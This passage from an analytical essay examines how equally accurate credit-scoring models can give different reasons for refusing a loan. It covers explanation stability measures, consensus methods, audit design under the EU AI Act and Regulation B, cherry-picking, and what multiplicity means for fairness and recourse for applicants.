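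The choice of models has a larger effect. With the average correlations from Thackshanaramana's main study, a panel of the three boosting programs would score 0.72. Adding the random forest and the logistic regression would lower that to 0.57, and a panel of just XGBoost and logistic regression would score 0.43. A typical case could fall in any of the three bands, depending on the panel.

The score also gives the deployed model the same weight as each alternative. Suppose that four alternatives rank the inputs identically and the deployed model's ranking has a correlation of only 0.3 with theirs. Six pairs score 1 and four score 0.3, so the average is 0.72 and the explanation passes, even though the deployed model's ranking differs from all the others. An auditor of a particular notice should average only the pairs that include the deployed model.

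### Keeping only what every good model supports

Laberge, Pequignot and colleagues (2021), in *Partial Order in Chaos*, drop the averaging. They keep a statement such as "delinquency counted for more than history" only if it holds under every model within the tolerance. If two models disagree about which of two inputs matters more, the inputs stay unranked. If they disagree about whether an input raised or lowered the prediction, the method leaves that input out of the explanation.

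One illustration uses five neural networks trained on artificial data in which two inputs were equally important by design. Four networks ranked the second input above the first, and averaging the networks' attributions or ranks gave the same order. The fifth network did not, but it had the second-lowest error of the five, so there was no good reason to prefer the majority's ranking. The consensus method leaves the two inputs unranked and reports only that both matter more than a third input.

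For linear regression with squared error, nobody has to sample models, because a formula gives the whole range of an attribution across the Rashomon set:

$$\phi^{*}\pm c\sqrt{\epsilon'}$$

Here $\phi^{*}$ is the attribution under the best-fitting model, $\epsilon'$ is the extra error allowed, and $c$ depends on the training data and the person. Quadrupling $\epsilon'$ doubles the range. The method also covers kernel ridge regression (a more flexible relative of linear regression) and random forests, but not boosted trees or neural networks.

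Even a small error tolerance can remove a reason that seemed clear. In a model of house prices, Laberge and colleagues allowed $200 of extra error on houses worth roughly $50,000 to $500,000. Under the best-fitting model, the lack of a garage clearly lowered the price of the cheapest house. It had the opposite effect in some models within the tolerance, so the consensus explanation left the garage out.

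In the worked example, a category missing from a notice ranks third. No two categories keep the same order under all five models that produce a refusal, so the consensus method reports no ranking. Tightening the tolerance to 0.005 removes alternative 3, and the method then reports only that delinquency counted for more than history. Adding models can only remove statements, which makes the method cautious, but a single unusual model can remove a statement that all the others support.

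Laberge and colleagues suggest plotting how many statements still hold at each tolerance and choosing a point just before the number falls sharply. This is sensible for a researcher who wants a useful explanation, but an auditor who did this would be setting the standard after seeing the results.

### A proposal to disclose conflicts under the AI Act

Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that European law already gives providers of high-risk AI systems a reason to look for alternative models. Article 15 of the AI Act requires an appropriate level of accuracy. Annex IV requires the technical documentation to cover "degrees of accuracy for specific persons", and Article 13 requires similar information for deployers, the firms that use the system. Frohnapfel and colleagues argue that if equally accurate models are evenly divided on the outcome for one person, high overall accuracy is little evidence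 of how well the system performs for her.

Under the proposed audit, providers would deliberately search for models of comparable accuracy and give deployers a tool that reports a conflict ratio for each person. This ratio is the share of models on the minority side of the decision, so it runs from 0 to 0.5. In the worked example, one of the six qualifying models would accept the applicant, so the ratio is 1/6. Deployers would send cases with high ratios to a human reviewer or reconsider using the system for those cases. Providers would need to store only a few alternative models.

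The legal argument is plausible but not secure. The Act's full phrase is "specific persons or groups of persons", so a provider could reply that accuracy figures for groups are enough. The articles also do not mention alternative models.

The proposal covers conflicts between the models' predictions but not between their reasons. If every stored model refused an applicant, her conflict ratio would be zero even if the reasons for refusal differed from model to model. But a provider that had already stored the models could compute the reasons under each one with little extra work, and the tool would then do most of what the audit described here requires.

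### What the auditor needs to see

Testing fidelity requires only a way to submit profiles to the deployed model. Building fair alternatives also requires the training records as they stood when the bank built its model, the outcomes, the code that prepared the inputs, and the split between training and test sets. If an auditor lacked the outcomes and trained her models on the deployed model's scores instead, they would imitate the deployed model, and their agreement with it would prove very little.

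The bank's record of candidate models is almost as useful. A candidate that the bank trained, tested and nearly chose is much better evidence of what it could have deployed than a model an outsider builds later. Some lenders may already have these records from searching for models that treat groups more equally. *Selecting for Less Discriminatory Algorithms* (2025), which describes that kind of search, cites an example of two credit models with identical predictions, one influenced by gender and the other by income and tax history. If the bank kept no candidates, the auditor has to recreate the search, and the bank can argue that it would never have considered her models.

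A bank that wants presentable reasons, or an auditor who wants a finding, can abuse a free choice among equally accurate models. In *On the Definition and Detection of Cherry-Picking in Counterfactual Explanations*, Hinns, Goethals and colleagues (2026) studied how well an outsider can detect a related practice, the cherry-picking of explanations. They considered auditors with full access to the explanation procedure, partial access, or access only to the explanations. Detection was very limited in practice. Even with full access, the effect of cherry-picking was often smaller than the ordinary variation between legitimate settings.

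In one example, a lender has refused a woman's application, and five sets of changes would get her accepted. The lender's stated rule prefers the fewest changes, which makes the best set one that alters her income and her gender. The lender does not want to reveal that gender mattered, so after seeing the list it announces a different rule, which prefers the smallest total distance between the old and new files. A set that leaves gender alone now ranks first, by 1.025 to 1.044. Both rules are reasonable, and an auditor who learned only of the second would find nothing wrong.

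Hinns and colleagues therefore trust reproducible procedures and fixed rules more than detection afterwards. For an audit against alternative models, the auditor could file her plan with the regulator before she computes any alternative model's reasons. The plan would list the model families, ranges of settings, random seeds, number of models, stopping rule, tolerance, comparison measure and pass rule. She could still investigate something unexpected later, as long as she stated in her report that she had not planned it.

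Purchased models are harder to audit, because the vendor holds the training data and the lender may receive only a score. The auditor could treat the score as one input and build alternatives around it, but she would learn nothing about the reasons behind it. It would be better for the vendor to run the registered plan on its own computers under supervision and hand over only the reason categories for each refusal. The regulator could inspect the rest in confidence, much as the Court of Justice of the European Union allowed for trade secrets in its 2025 judgment.

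### What it would cost

Computing would probably be a minor expense for conventional credit models. If training one boosted-tree model takes two minutes, training 500 would take about 17 hours on one machine. If the bank uses five reason categories and one reference profile, explaining a refusal exactly takes 32 scores per model, so explaining 1,000 refusals under 500 models would take 16 million scores. At 100,000 scores a second, that is less than three minutes. Averaging over 50 reference profiles would increase the scoring time to a little over two hours. If the machine costs a few dollars an hour, the total would be less than $100.

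A random sample of 1,000 refusals would measure the bank's overall rate of disagreement to within about three percentage points. Training 500 alternatives would take a lot of computing time if each were a neural network that needed hours to train, and Hsu and Calmon caution that even their directed search becomes burdensome with millions of records.

Staff time would cost far more. Someone has to reconstruct the training data, agree on the reason categories with the bank, and check that the bank could lawfully use each alternative model. That could easily take several weeks for a first audit. Once the 500 alternatives exist, though, explaining one more refusal under all of them requires computing only 16,000 scores.

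## What should follow when alternative models disagree

Suppose an auditor confirms that the bank's notice describes Model A correctly, then finds that many alternative models would have produced other reasons. The bank can reply that the notice is still true, because it explains why the model the bank actually used refused this person. Similarly, if a loan officer turns someone down because of her arrears, his reason remains true even if a colleague would have turned her down for a short credit history.

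This is a correct defence of the notice, since Regulation B requires lenders to disclose the factors they actually scored. The principle behind AXE also implies that explanations should differ when the models do.

Disagreement is more of a problem for the bank's claim that it was right to use Model A. Model B is equally accurate, so the bank can't use accuracy, the usual defense of a model, to justify giving missed payments so much weight and credit history so little. It may have another justification, such as easier maintenance. If it has none, it accidentally determined which reasons the applicant would get when it picked a model. Thackshanaramana makes this point by calling model selection "an explanation choice". How much that matters depends on whether the bank owes anyone a justification for its choice, and the laws on explanations don't require one.

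Disagreement also limits what the applicant can learn from her notice. She can correctly read "missed payments" as a statement about how this bank scored her, even if other models produce different reasons. But if she takes it to be the main weakness in her finances, or what the next lender will mind most, Model B is evidence that she is wrong. Thackshanaramana says that when agreement is low, no single model's explanation should serve as the official reason. That can't be right under American credit law, where the official reasons are those of the model that made the decision, however few other models share them.

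### Whether both explanations could be right

Thackshanaramana takes seriously, but rejects, the view that disagreement is harmless because different models capture different aspects of the same pattern and their explanations complement each other. Thackshanaramana argues that, if this were true, disagreement would be spread evenly across people and analysts could interpret it. Instead, the Explanation Reliability Score separates stable cases sharply from unstable ones, and disagreement looks more like a lottery.

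This answer is weak because complementary models need not disagree evenly. Two models that treat card debt differently, for example, might give different reasons to heavy card users and the same reasons to everyone else. Thackshanaramana's main finding is also that disagreement follows the model family, so it is not random. The paper concedes that its argument relies on aggregate results, and that someone choosing between models for a particular dataset might find the disagreement informative.

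When two models give different explanations, it helps to ask whether both could be true of the same thing. For the bank whose customers all have the same credit limit, "high balance" and "high utilization" describe the same debt, so they complement each other. Models A and B, by contrast, estimate default risks of 8 per cent and 30 per cent for people with a clean payment record and a two-year history. At most one of these estimates can match how often such people default. Even complementary reasons aren't interchangeable in law, because the bank is allowed to report only the factors it scored.

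### Changing what the notice says

The mildest response is to keep the deployed model's reasons and add a warning that other models of similar accuracy might have given different ones. The notice still meets the duty to state the actual reasons. But if the same warning appears on every notice, an applicant learns nothing from it about her own case. She could also take it to mean that the refusal was doubtful, even if every alternative model had refused her. It would be more useful to warn her that the bank may change its model before she reapplies.

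Another response is to report only the reasons that the alternatives share. In the earlier example, no reason appeared under all five models that refused the applicant, so the notice would be blank. Reporting the reasons that appear under a majority of the models would fill the notice but could make it false. Suppose the bank had deployed alternative 1, whose two reasons were delinquency and length of history. Delinquency and utilization each appeared under most of the five models, so the notice would replace length of history, one of the deployed model's principal reasons, with utilization, which ranked lower in that model.

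The bank could instead print only the deployed model's reasons that most alternative models support. Every reason on the notice would be true, but the notice could omit a principal reason, which Regulation B forbids. The bank could lawfully print all the deployed model's reasons and mark the ones that most alternatives share, but few applicants would know what to do with the mark.

### Sending the case to a person

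When agreement is low, Thackshanaramana would send the case to human review instead of giving the person any model's explanation. If a loan officer then makes the decision, the notice has to include the officer's reasons. But the notice would be misleading if the officer left the model's refusal in place and merely picked the most plausible of the competing explanations.

It is also unclear what the officer should resolve. If every alternative model refuses the applicant, disagreement about the reasons is no evidence that the applicant would repay. Review makes more sense when some alternatives would have accepted her, but even then the score may sway the officer. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) describes a field experiment in selective college admissions that tests for this by randomly showing reviewers the score from one of two equally accurate models. If applicants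 fare better when the reviewer sees the more favourable score, the arbitrary choice of model still affects the decision despite the review. A bank could run the same experiment on its loan officers.

A score can also continue to influence decisions after a reviewer has rejected it. Catalan prisons have used RisCanvi since 2009 to estimate the risk of reoffending. *Model Multiplicity and Predictive Arbitrariness in Recidivism Risk Assessment* (Singh and Castillo, 2026) mentions reports of several cases in which staff lowered a high score and justified the change, but prosecutors still cited the original score when they opposed parole.

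### Deploying several models together

A bank can also deal with disagreement by changing the system that makes the decision. Averaging the explanations from Models A and B would leave that system unchanged. Missed payments would get 17.5 points (the average of 27 and 8) and short history 18.5 (the average of 9 and 28), which describes neither model. If the bank deployed Model A, a notice based on these averages would wrongly list short history ahead of missed payments.

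Now suppose the bank deploys the average, scoring every applicant under both models and using the mean. The same figures become a correct explanation, because Shapley values have a convenient property. With the same reference profile and the same scale for the scores,

$$\phi_k\!\left(\frac{f_A+f_B}{2}\right)=\frac{\phi_k(f_A)+\phi_k(f_B)}{2}$$

where $f_A$ and $f_B$ are the two models' scores and $\phi_k$ is the share of input $k$. The table compares this system with another that uses whichever model gives the lower score:

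| | Model A | Model B | Average | Lower score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference profile | 4% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Three missed payments, ten-year history | 26% | 10% | 18% | 10% |
| No missed payments, two-year history | 8% | 30% | 19% | 8% |
| Applicant | 40% | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Share of missed payments (points) | 27 | 8 | 17.5 | 19 |
| Share of short history (points) | 9 | 28 | 18.5 | 17 |

Averaging has drawbacks. The bank has to validate and maintain every model in the panel, and Singh and Castillo object that combining models makes a system harder to interpret. The average also depends on which models the bank chooses. But averaging is an old remedy for unstable predictions, and a large panel would probably give more stable reasons than a single model.

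Singh and Castillo prefer to use the lowest score when models disagree. Using a pool of simple scoring models for RisCanvi, they compared this policy with averaging the scores and with choosing a model at random for each person. The lowest-score policy had the highest balanced accuracy, which is the average of the shares of reoffenders and non-reoffenders classified correctly. Compared with a typical single scoring model, it reduced the share of non-reoffenders wrongly classed as likely to reoffend from 43.0 to 27.8 per cent, but raised the share of reoffenders missed from 17.0 to 31.1 per cent.

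The results may not carry over to lending. Singh and Castillo attribute part of the policy's success to their training records, which lacked recently released people who had not reoffended. About 55 per cent of the people in them had reoffended, against 29 per cent in the test group. Singh and Castillo also base their case for the policy on the principle that doubt should favour the defendant, which they extend only to punitive decisions. A loan that the applicant can't repay harms her as well as the bank.

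They also say that each assessment under this policy remains attributable to a single scoring model. That is true of the score, but an explanation also depends on how the score would change if the file were different. With a ten-year history, the applicant would score 26 per cent under Model A but 10 per cent under the policy, because Model B would then give the lower score. A notice that explained Model A alone would understate the importance of her short history, so the bank would have to explain the whole procedure, as the last column of the table does.

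### Simpler models and better records

Cynthia Rudin argued in 2019 that firms making high-stakes decisions should stop explaining black boxes and use interpretable models instead. In a short scorecard, for example, the model consists of the points assigned to each factor, so a lender doesn't need separate software to estimate how the model reached a score. The lender still has to choose a reference profile to compare the applicant with before it can pick the principal reasons for its decision.

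Simple models can be less accurate, as critics warn, but the size of the gap depends on the data and on how carefully developers build the simple model. Breiman argued in 2001 that accuracy and simplicity conflict in prediction, and in Thackshanaramana's study logistic regression was about three percentage points less accurate than boosted trees. A loss of that size could mean many more bad loans or mistaken refusals. But on data from 1,881 people released from Catalan prisons in 2019, Singh and Castillo's scoring models had an average balanced accuracy of 70.0 per cent, against 70.7 per cent for CatBoost, a boosted-tree program that an outside audit had recommended as a replacement for RisCanvi's model.

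Even among simple models, the reasons a person gets can depend on which model is used. Singh and Castillo found 78 scoring models with similar accuracy and similar error rates across groups. Two picked at random made the same prediction about a person 91 per cent of the time, and all 78 agreed about nearly 70 per cent of people, but the number of points they gave to particular factors varied considerably. Two prisons using different models from this set could each state their reasons exactly and still give different reasons. The models did share a useful constraint, since no factor could count against a person in one model and in her favour in another.

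A bank could also prefer the candidate model whose reasons are most widely shared by the other candidates. This wouldn't make its notices less truthful, but agreement among models is a poor reason to give up accuracy or fairness. Keeping reasons stable when the bank retrains its own model is a better goal, because customers who act on a notice will return to the same bank.

The bank can record its reasons for choosing whichever model it deploys. Ganesh and colleagues usefully distinguish between intentional, conventional and arbitrary choices. They would not call a developer's choice intentional if she used a ready-made model because nothing else was available, even if she understood the consequences. Most choices are a mixture of these types. For example, the bank might record that it chose boosted trees for accuracy, kept the software's default settings out of habit, and used the first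 random seed it tried.

This doesn't change the notice, so it can't conflict with the duty to give the actual reasons. It also offers some protection against abuse. Ganesh and colleagues describe research showing that firms can search among good models for one whose explanations look acceptable, a practice they call "regulatory-washing". A dated record of the choice, made before anyone computed explanations for individual applicants, would make such a search harder to hide.

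### What fair-lending searches can and cannot justify

Some lenders already examine models they don't deploy, looking for one that treats groups more equally. The effects test encouraged these searches, because a lender that defended an unequal outcome by citing its model's accuracy could lose if a fairer alternative was just as accurate. In 2024 Black, Koepke and colleagues argued in *Less Discriminatory Algorithms* that firms in credit, housing and employment should have a duty to search for fairer models themselves, since equally accurate alternatives almost always exist.

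*Be Intentional About Fairness!* adds evidence that searching for a fairer model is worthwhile. A model drawn at random from the Rashomon set was usually much less fair than the fairest one in it, so a firm that selects only for accuracy can't expect to find the fairer model by chance. In 2025 the paper's authors argued that firms still faced liability despite an executive order against disparate-impact enforcement. The April 2026 rule has since removed disparate impact as a ground for liability under Regulation B.

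These searches show that comparing a deployed model with unused ones is feasible and within ordinary lending practice, but not that a lender should act on every difference it finds. The goal of a search for less discriminatory models is a smaller gap between groups. If Model B performs as well as the deployed Model A and refuses fewer qualified women, the lender has a reason to switch. If the models refuse the same people and differ only in their reasons, switching replaces one set of reasons with another, and the next auditor would still find that the two models disagree.

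The analogy works better when one set of reasons is preferable on independent grounds. For instance, Model B might rely on a proxy for national origin, or on a factor that applicants can't change. The bank could then explain why Model A was the better choice in terms of discrimination or recourse, and the disagreement between the models would only have drawn attention to the problem.

### Does an arbitrary choice wrong the applicant?

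The philosophers Kathleen Creel and Deborah Hellman argue that an isolated arbitrary decision doesn't wrong anyone unless some other right makes the arbitrariness matter. They mainly have in mind a lender whose method serves its own aims badly. It loses money, but it has no duty to applicants to pursue profit efficiently. If it refuses someone because of her race, it wrongs her for a reason other than arbitrariness. They also deny that legal rights to an explanation imply a right to non-arbitrary decisions, since explanations can help people detect discrimination or correct their records whether or not such a right exists.

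Their view changes when most lenders use the same system, or systems trained on the same data, because one arbitrary pattern can then shut a person out of credit altogether. This complicates the idea that agreement between models is good for applicants. If every lender used Model A, the applicant's notice would be a reliable guide to the whole market, but she could not go to another lender that would judge her differently, which is how Fischl got his car loan.

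*When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter of a textbook by Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan, takes a stricter view of single decisions. Most people would not tolerate a lender that decided by tossing a coin, even if applicants could go elsewhere. The chapter argues that when the stakes are high, firms owe people a justification for how they decide, out of respect for those people's interests.

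An arbitrary choice between Models A and B is easier to defend than a coin toss between applicants. The textbook's example of arbitrariness is a coach who picks a running team by the colour of people's shoes, which has nothing to do with winning. A bank that chose Model A at random would still refuse people because of missed payments, which do predict default. The bank could justify relying on missed payments, but not relying on them more than Model B does.

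Black, Raghavan and Barocas (2022), in *Model Multiplicity*, ask how a firm can justify an unfavourable outcome when an equally accurate model would have treated the person better. The applicant in the earlier example has a serious complaint of this kind, because alternative 5 would have accepted her. If every alternative had refused her, the choice of model would have affected what she learned about the refusal but not whether she got this loan, so the harm would depend mostly on what she did with that information.

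*On Arbitrary Predictions from Equally Valid Models* (2025) identifies a different harm in medicine, arguing that patients can't meaningfully consent to a decision if its rationale varies unpredictably between equally valid models. The argument is weaker in lending, where lenders don't ask applicants to consent to the particular reasons for a refusal.

Arbitrariness may also affect some groups more than others. Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues (2024), in *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals*, trained neural networks on 2,779 job applications to Canadian companies and found that predictions varied more between similarly good models for women than for men. They argue that such a disparity could count as discrimination under Canadian law even if every model selected the same share of each group. People whose results depend more on the choice of model find it harder to predict where they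 will succeed and to plan accordingly. An employer could try to justify the difference. The study didn't compare reasons, but a similar argument would apply if one group's reasons changed more often from model to model.

### Recourse when the model changes

The applicant's options depend on which system the bank uses when she reapplies. Clearing her missed payments would be enough only under Model A. A ten-year history would be enough only under Model B, and she would have to wait eight years to have one. If the bank used the average or the lower of the two models' scores, either change alone would be enough.

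Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues give a similar example from hiring. A rejected candidate learns that more experience would help, gains it and applies again, but the employer has since updated its model, which now favours another degree. They stress that this can happen even if the applicants and the labour market stay the same, because retraining can produce a different but equally good model. In their review of the field, Ganesh and colleagues report that counterfactual advice from one good model often fails under other good models.

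A bank has more freedom in giving advice than in giving reasons, because American law requires it to tell the applicant what counted against her but not how to get accepted. The bank could therefore test possible changes against several models and recommend only those that work under most of them, as long as it still gave Model A's actual reasons. This approach can lead the bank to recommend more than applicants need to do. In the running example, the only combination that works under both Model A and Model B is a clean record and a ten-year history, although Model A requires only the clean record.

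Alternatively, the bank could honour its advice. It might promise that if someone makes a recommended change within a year and the new model would refuse her, it will assess her under the old one. The promise would cost the bank little if the two models were about equally accurate. If the bank had replaced the old model because it had started failing to predict defaults, the promise would need an exception, which the bank should state when it gives the advice.

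### What lenders can reasonably object to

Lenders have good reason to resist some of these measures. A large bank with its own modelling team can retrain 500 models cheaply, but a small lender that buys its scores may have no training records and nobody to interpret the results. It would be fairer to ask the vendor to run one audit for all its clients. Even for large banks, a regulator could learn most of what it needs to know from a periodic sample of refusals, without an audit of every notice.

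The risk of confusing applicants is a good reason to keep most of the results out of notices. An applicant who receives the reasons from five models can't tell which ones led to her refusal. Both American and European law also already favour short explanations. The comparison is more useful to the people who select and examine models, because they can act on it.

The hardest objection to answer is that comparing models exposes a bank to legal risk. An audit report might show that an equally accurate model would have accepted a particular applicant, or would have relied less on a factor that disadvantages immigrants. The applicant's lawyer would want that report, which gives the bank a reason not to make the comparison. A regulator could weaken this incentive by stating that disagreement between models is not in itself a violation. It should not extend that protection to notices that misdescribe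 the deployed model, which a bank would have to correct however it discovered them.
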